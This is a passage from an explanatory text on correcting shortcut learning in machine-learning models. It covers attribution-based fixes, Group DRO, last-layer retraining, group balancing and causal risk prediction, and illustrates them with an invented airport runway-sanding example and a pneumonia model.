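The forecast is 2.8% without sand and 34% with it, as before. But the curve is flat at both ends, so its derivative is zero for every real landing. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, even though sand is still the model's only input. An interventional SHAP value would reveal the model's dependence on sand, because it compares the forecasts for actual values of the input.

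Real networks can show a similar mismatch. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, describe a cycle in which analysts find a shortcut, locate it in the images, correct the model and test it again. They planted text in one class of skin photographs and tried several corrections. To test them, they added the text to every test image and measured both the network's accuracy and the share of LRP scores that fell on the text:

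| Network and correction | Scores on the text | Accuracy, text in every image | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, none | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18, gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, gradient penalty | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
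| EfficientNet-B0, direction added in training | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The gradient penalty removed most of the highlighting in VGG-16, but the text still misled the network on most images. Adding the direction to EfficientNet's training barely changed the highlighting but made the network much more accurate. Anyone who judged these corrections by the heat maps would have chosen the worse one. The penalty used gradients and the maps used LRP, so a correction can look better than it is even when it is checked with a different attribution method. Anders and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone can change a model's attribution maps almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions.

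The cycle is useful because a model can have several shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues corrected one network for skin markings, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that old shortcuts did not return. Accuracy on images with added plasters rose from 71.5% to 74.5%, and accuracy on the original images hardly changed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the artefact's direction to find affected images that analysts had missed.

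It is safer to check the correction by repeating the earlier tests, such as switching the input and trying the model under a new policy, and to use the attribution plot only to find the next problem.

### Balancing the groups

Some corrections require only labels for the suspected shortcut, not attributions. An analyst uses these labels to divide the cases into groups, such as cows on grass, cows on beaches, camels on grass and camels on beaches. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

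Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to reduce its loss in the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss}_\theta \mid \text{group } g\bigr].$$

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) favours a method that needs less computation, retraining only the last layer on a small dataset in which the groups are balanced. The idea is that ordinary training has already taught the network to recognise the animal as well as the background, so only the final weighting needs to change. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

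The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with corrections based on attributions. The attribution-based methods improved average and worst-group accuracy substantially more, and Group DRO generally did better than last-layer retraining. In one artificial dataset, a model misclassified nearly all the minority cases before Group DRO and about half of them afterwards, but lost some accuracy in the majority groups. Group DRO was easier to tune because it had only one setting to choose.

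High worst-group accuracy does not prove that the shortcut is gone, because the network's internal values can still depend on the spurious attribute (*BiasFlow*, 2026). This dependence matters less if the network's predictions no longer use the attribute, but another classifier built on the same network could use it again.

Worst-group accuracy also works better for classifying images than for forecasting risk. If the sand model warns whenever its forecast exceeds 10%, it is right for 88.7% of landings but wrong for every slippery landing on an unsanded runway, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The correct model of ice and sand reaches only 29% in the same group, because most of those landings happened on runways without ice, where nobody could have predicted them.

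Balancing can even damage the correct model. Suppose the airport gives equal total weight to the four combinations of sanded or unsanded and slippery or not, then refits a model with ice and sand. On runways without ice, the model now forecasts a 42% risk of a slippery landing without sand and 4% with it, although the true risk is 2% either way. Balancing removed the overall link between sand and slippery landings, which was a real consequence of ice. The model compensates by treating sand as protective on bare runways, where it has no effect. Balancing is therefore a poor remedy for sand, though it makes sense for a copyright tag, which has no legitimate link with horses.

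### Predicting the risk without sand

If the airport wants to know whether to sand a runway, it needs a model of the risk under each choice, as van Geloven and colleagues recommend for treatment decisions. For a runway with recorded conditions $x$, the risk without sand is

$$P\bigl(\text{slippery} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no sand}),\, x\bigr).$$

Under certain assumptions, this equals the share of slippery landings among unsanded runways with the same conditions. For the invented airport with a complete record of ice, that share is 70% on icy runways and 2% on bare ones. With sand, the risks are 50% and 2%, so crews should sand only icy runways. These forecasts stay valid if the crews change how often they sand.

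The action must first be clearly defined. If "sanded" covers both a light scattering and a thick layer, the model predicts the effect of the mix of the two that crews used in the past, and they may use a different mix next time.

The recorded conditions must also include every common cause of sanding and slippery landings. Sanded and unsanded runways with the same recorded conditions are then comparable, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. This fails for the inspector who misses 40% of the icy landings. Unsanded runways with no reported ice were slippery 2.3% of the time, so the model would predict 2.3% for any runway with no reported ice if it were left unsanded. But crews had noticed ice on many of the sanded runways that the inspector had passed as clear. Without sand, 32% of landings on those runways would have been slippery. The hidden cause must therefore still be measured,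 even after changing the question.

Finally, the records must contain both choices under each set of conditions, a requirement called *positivity*. If crews sanded every icy runway, the data would contain no examples of unsanded ice, and the model would have to extrapolate.

The pneumonia model should predict each patient's risk of death if sent home. The records include too few patients with asthma who went home, and the hospital could not reasonably send such patients home at random to measure their risk. It would need evidence from places where similar patients were treated at home.
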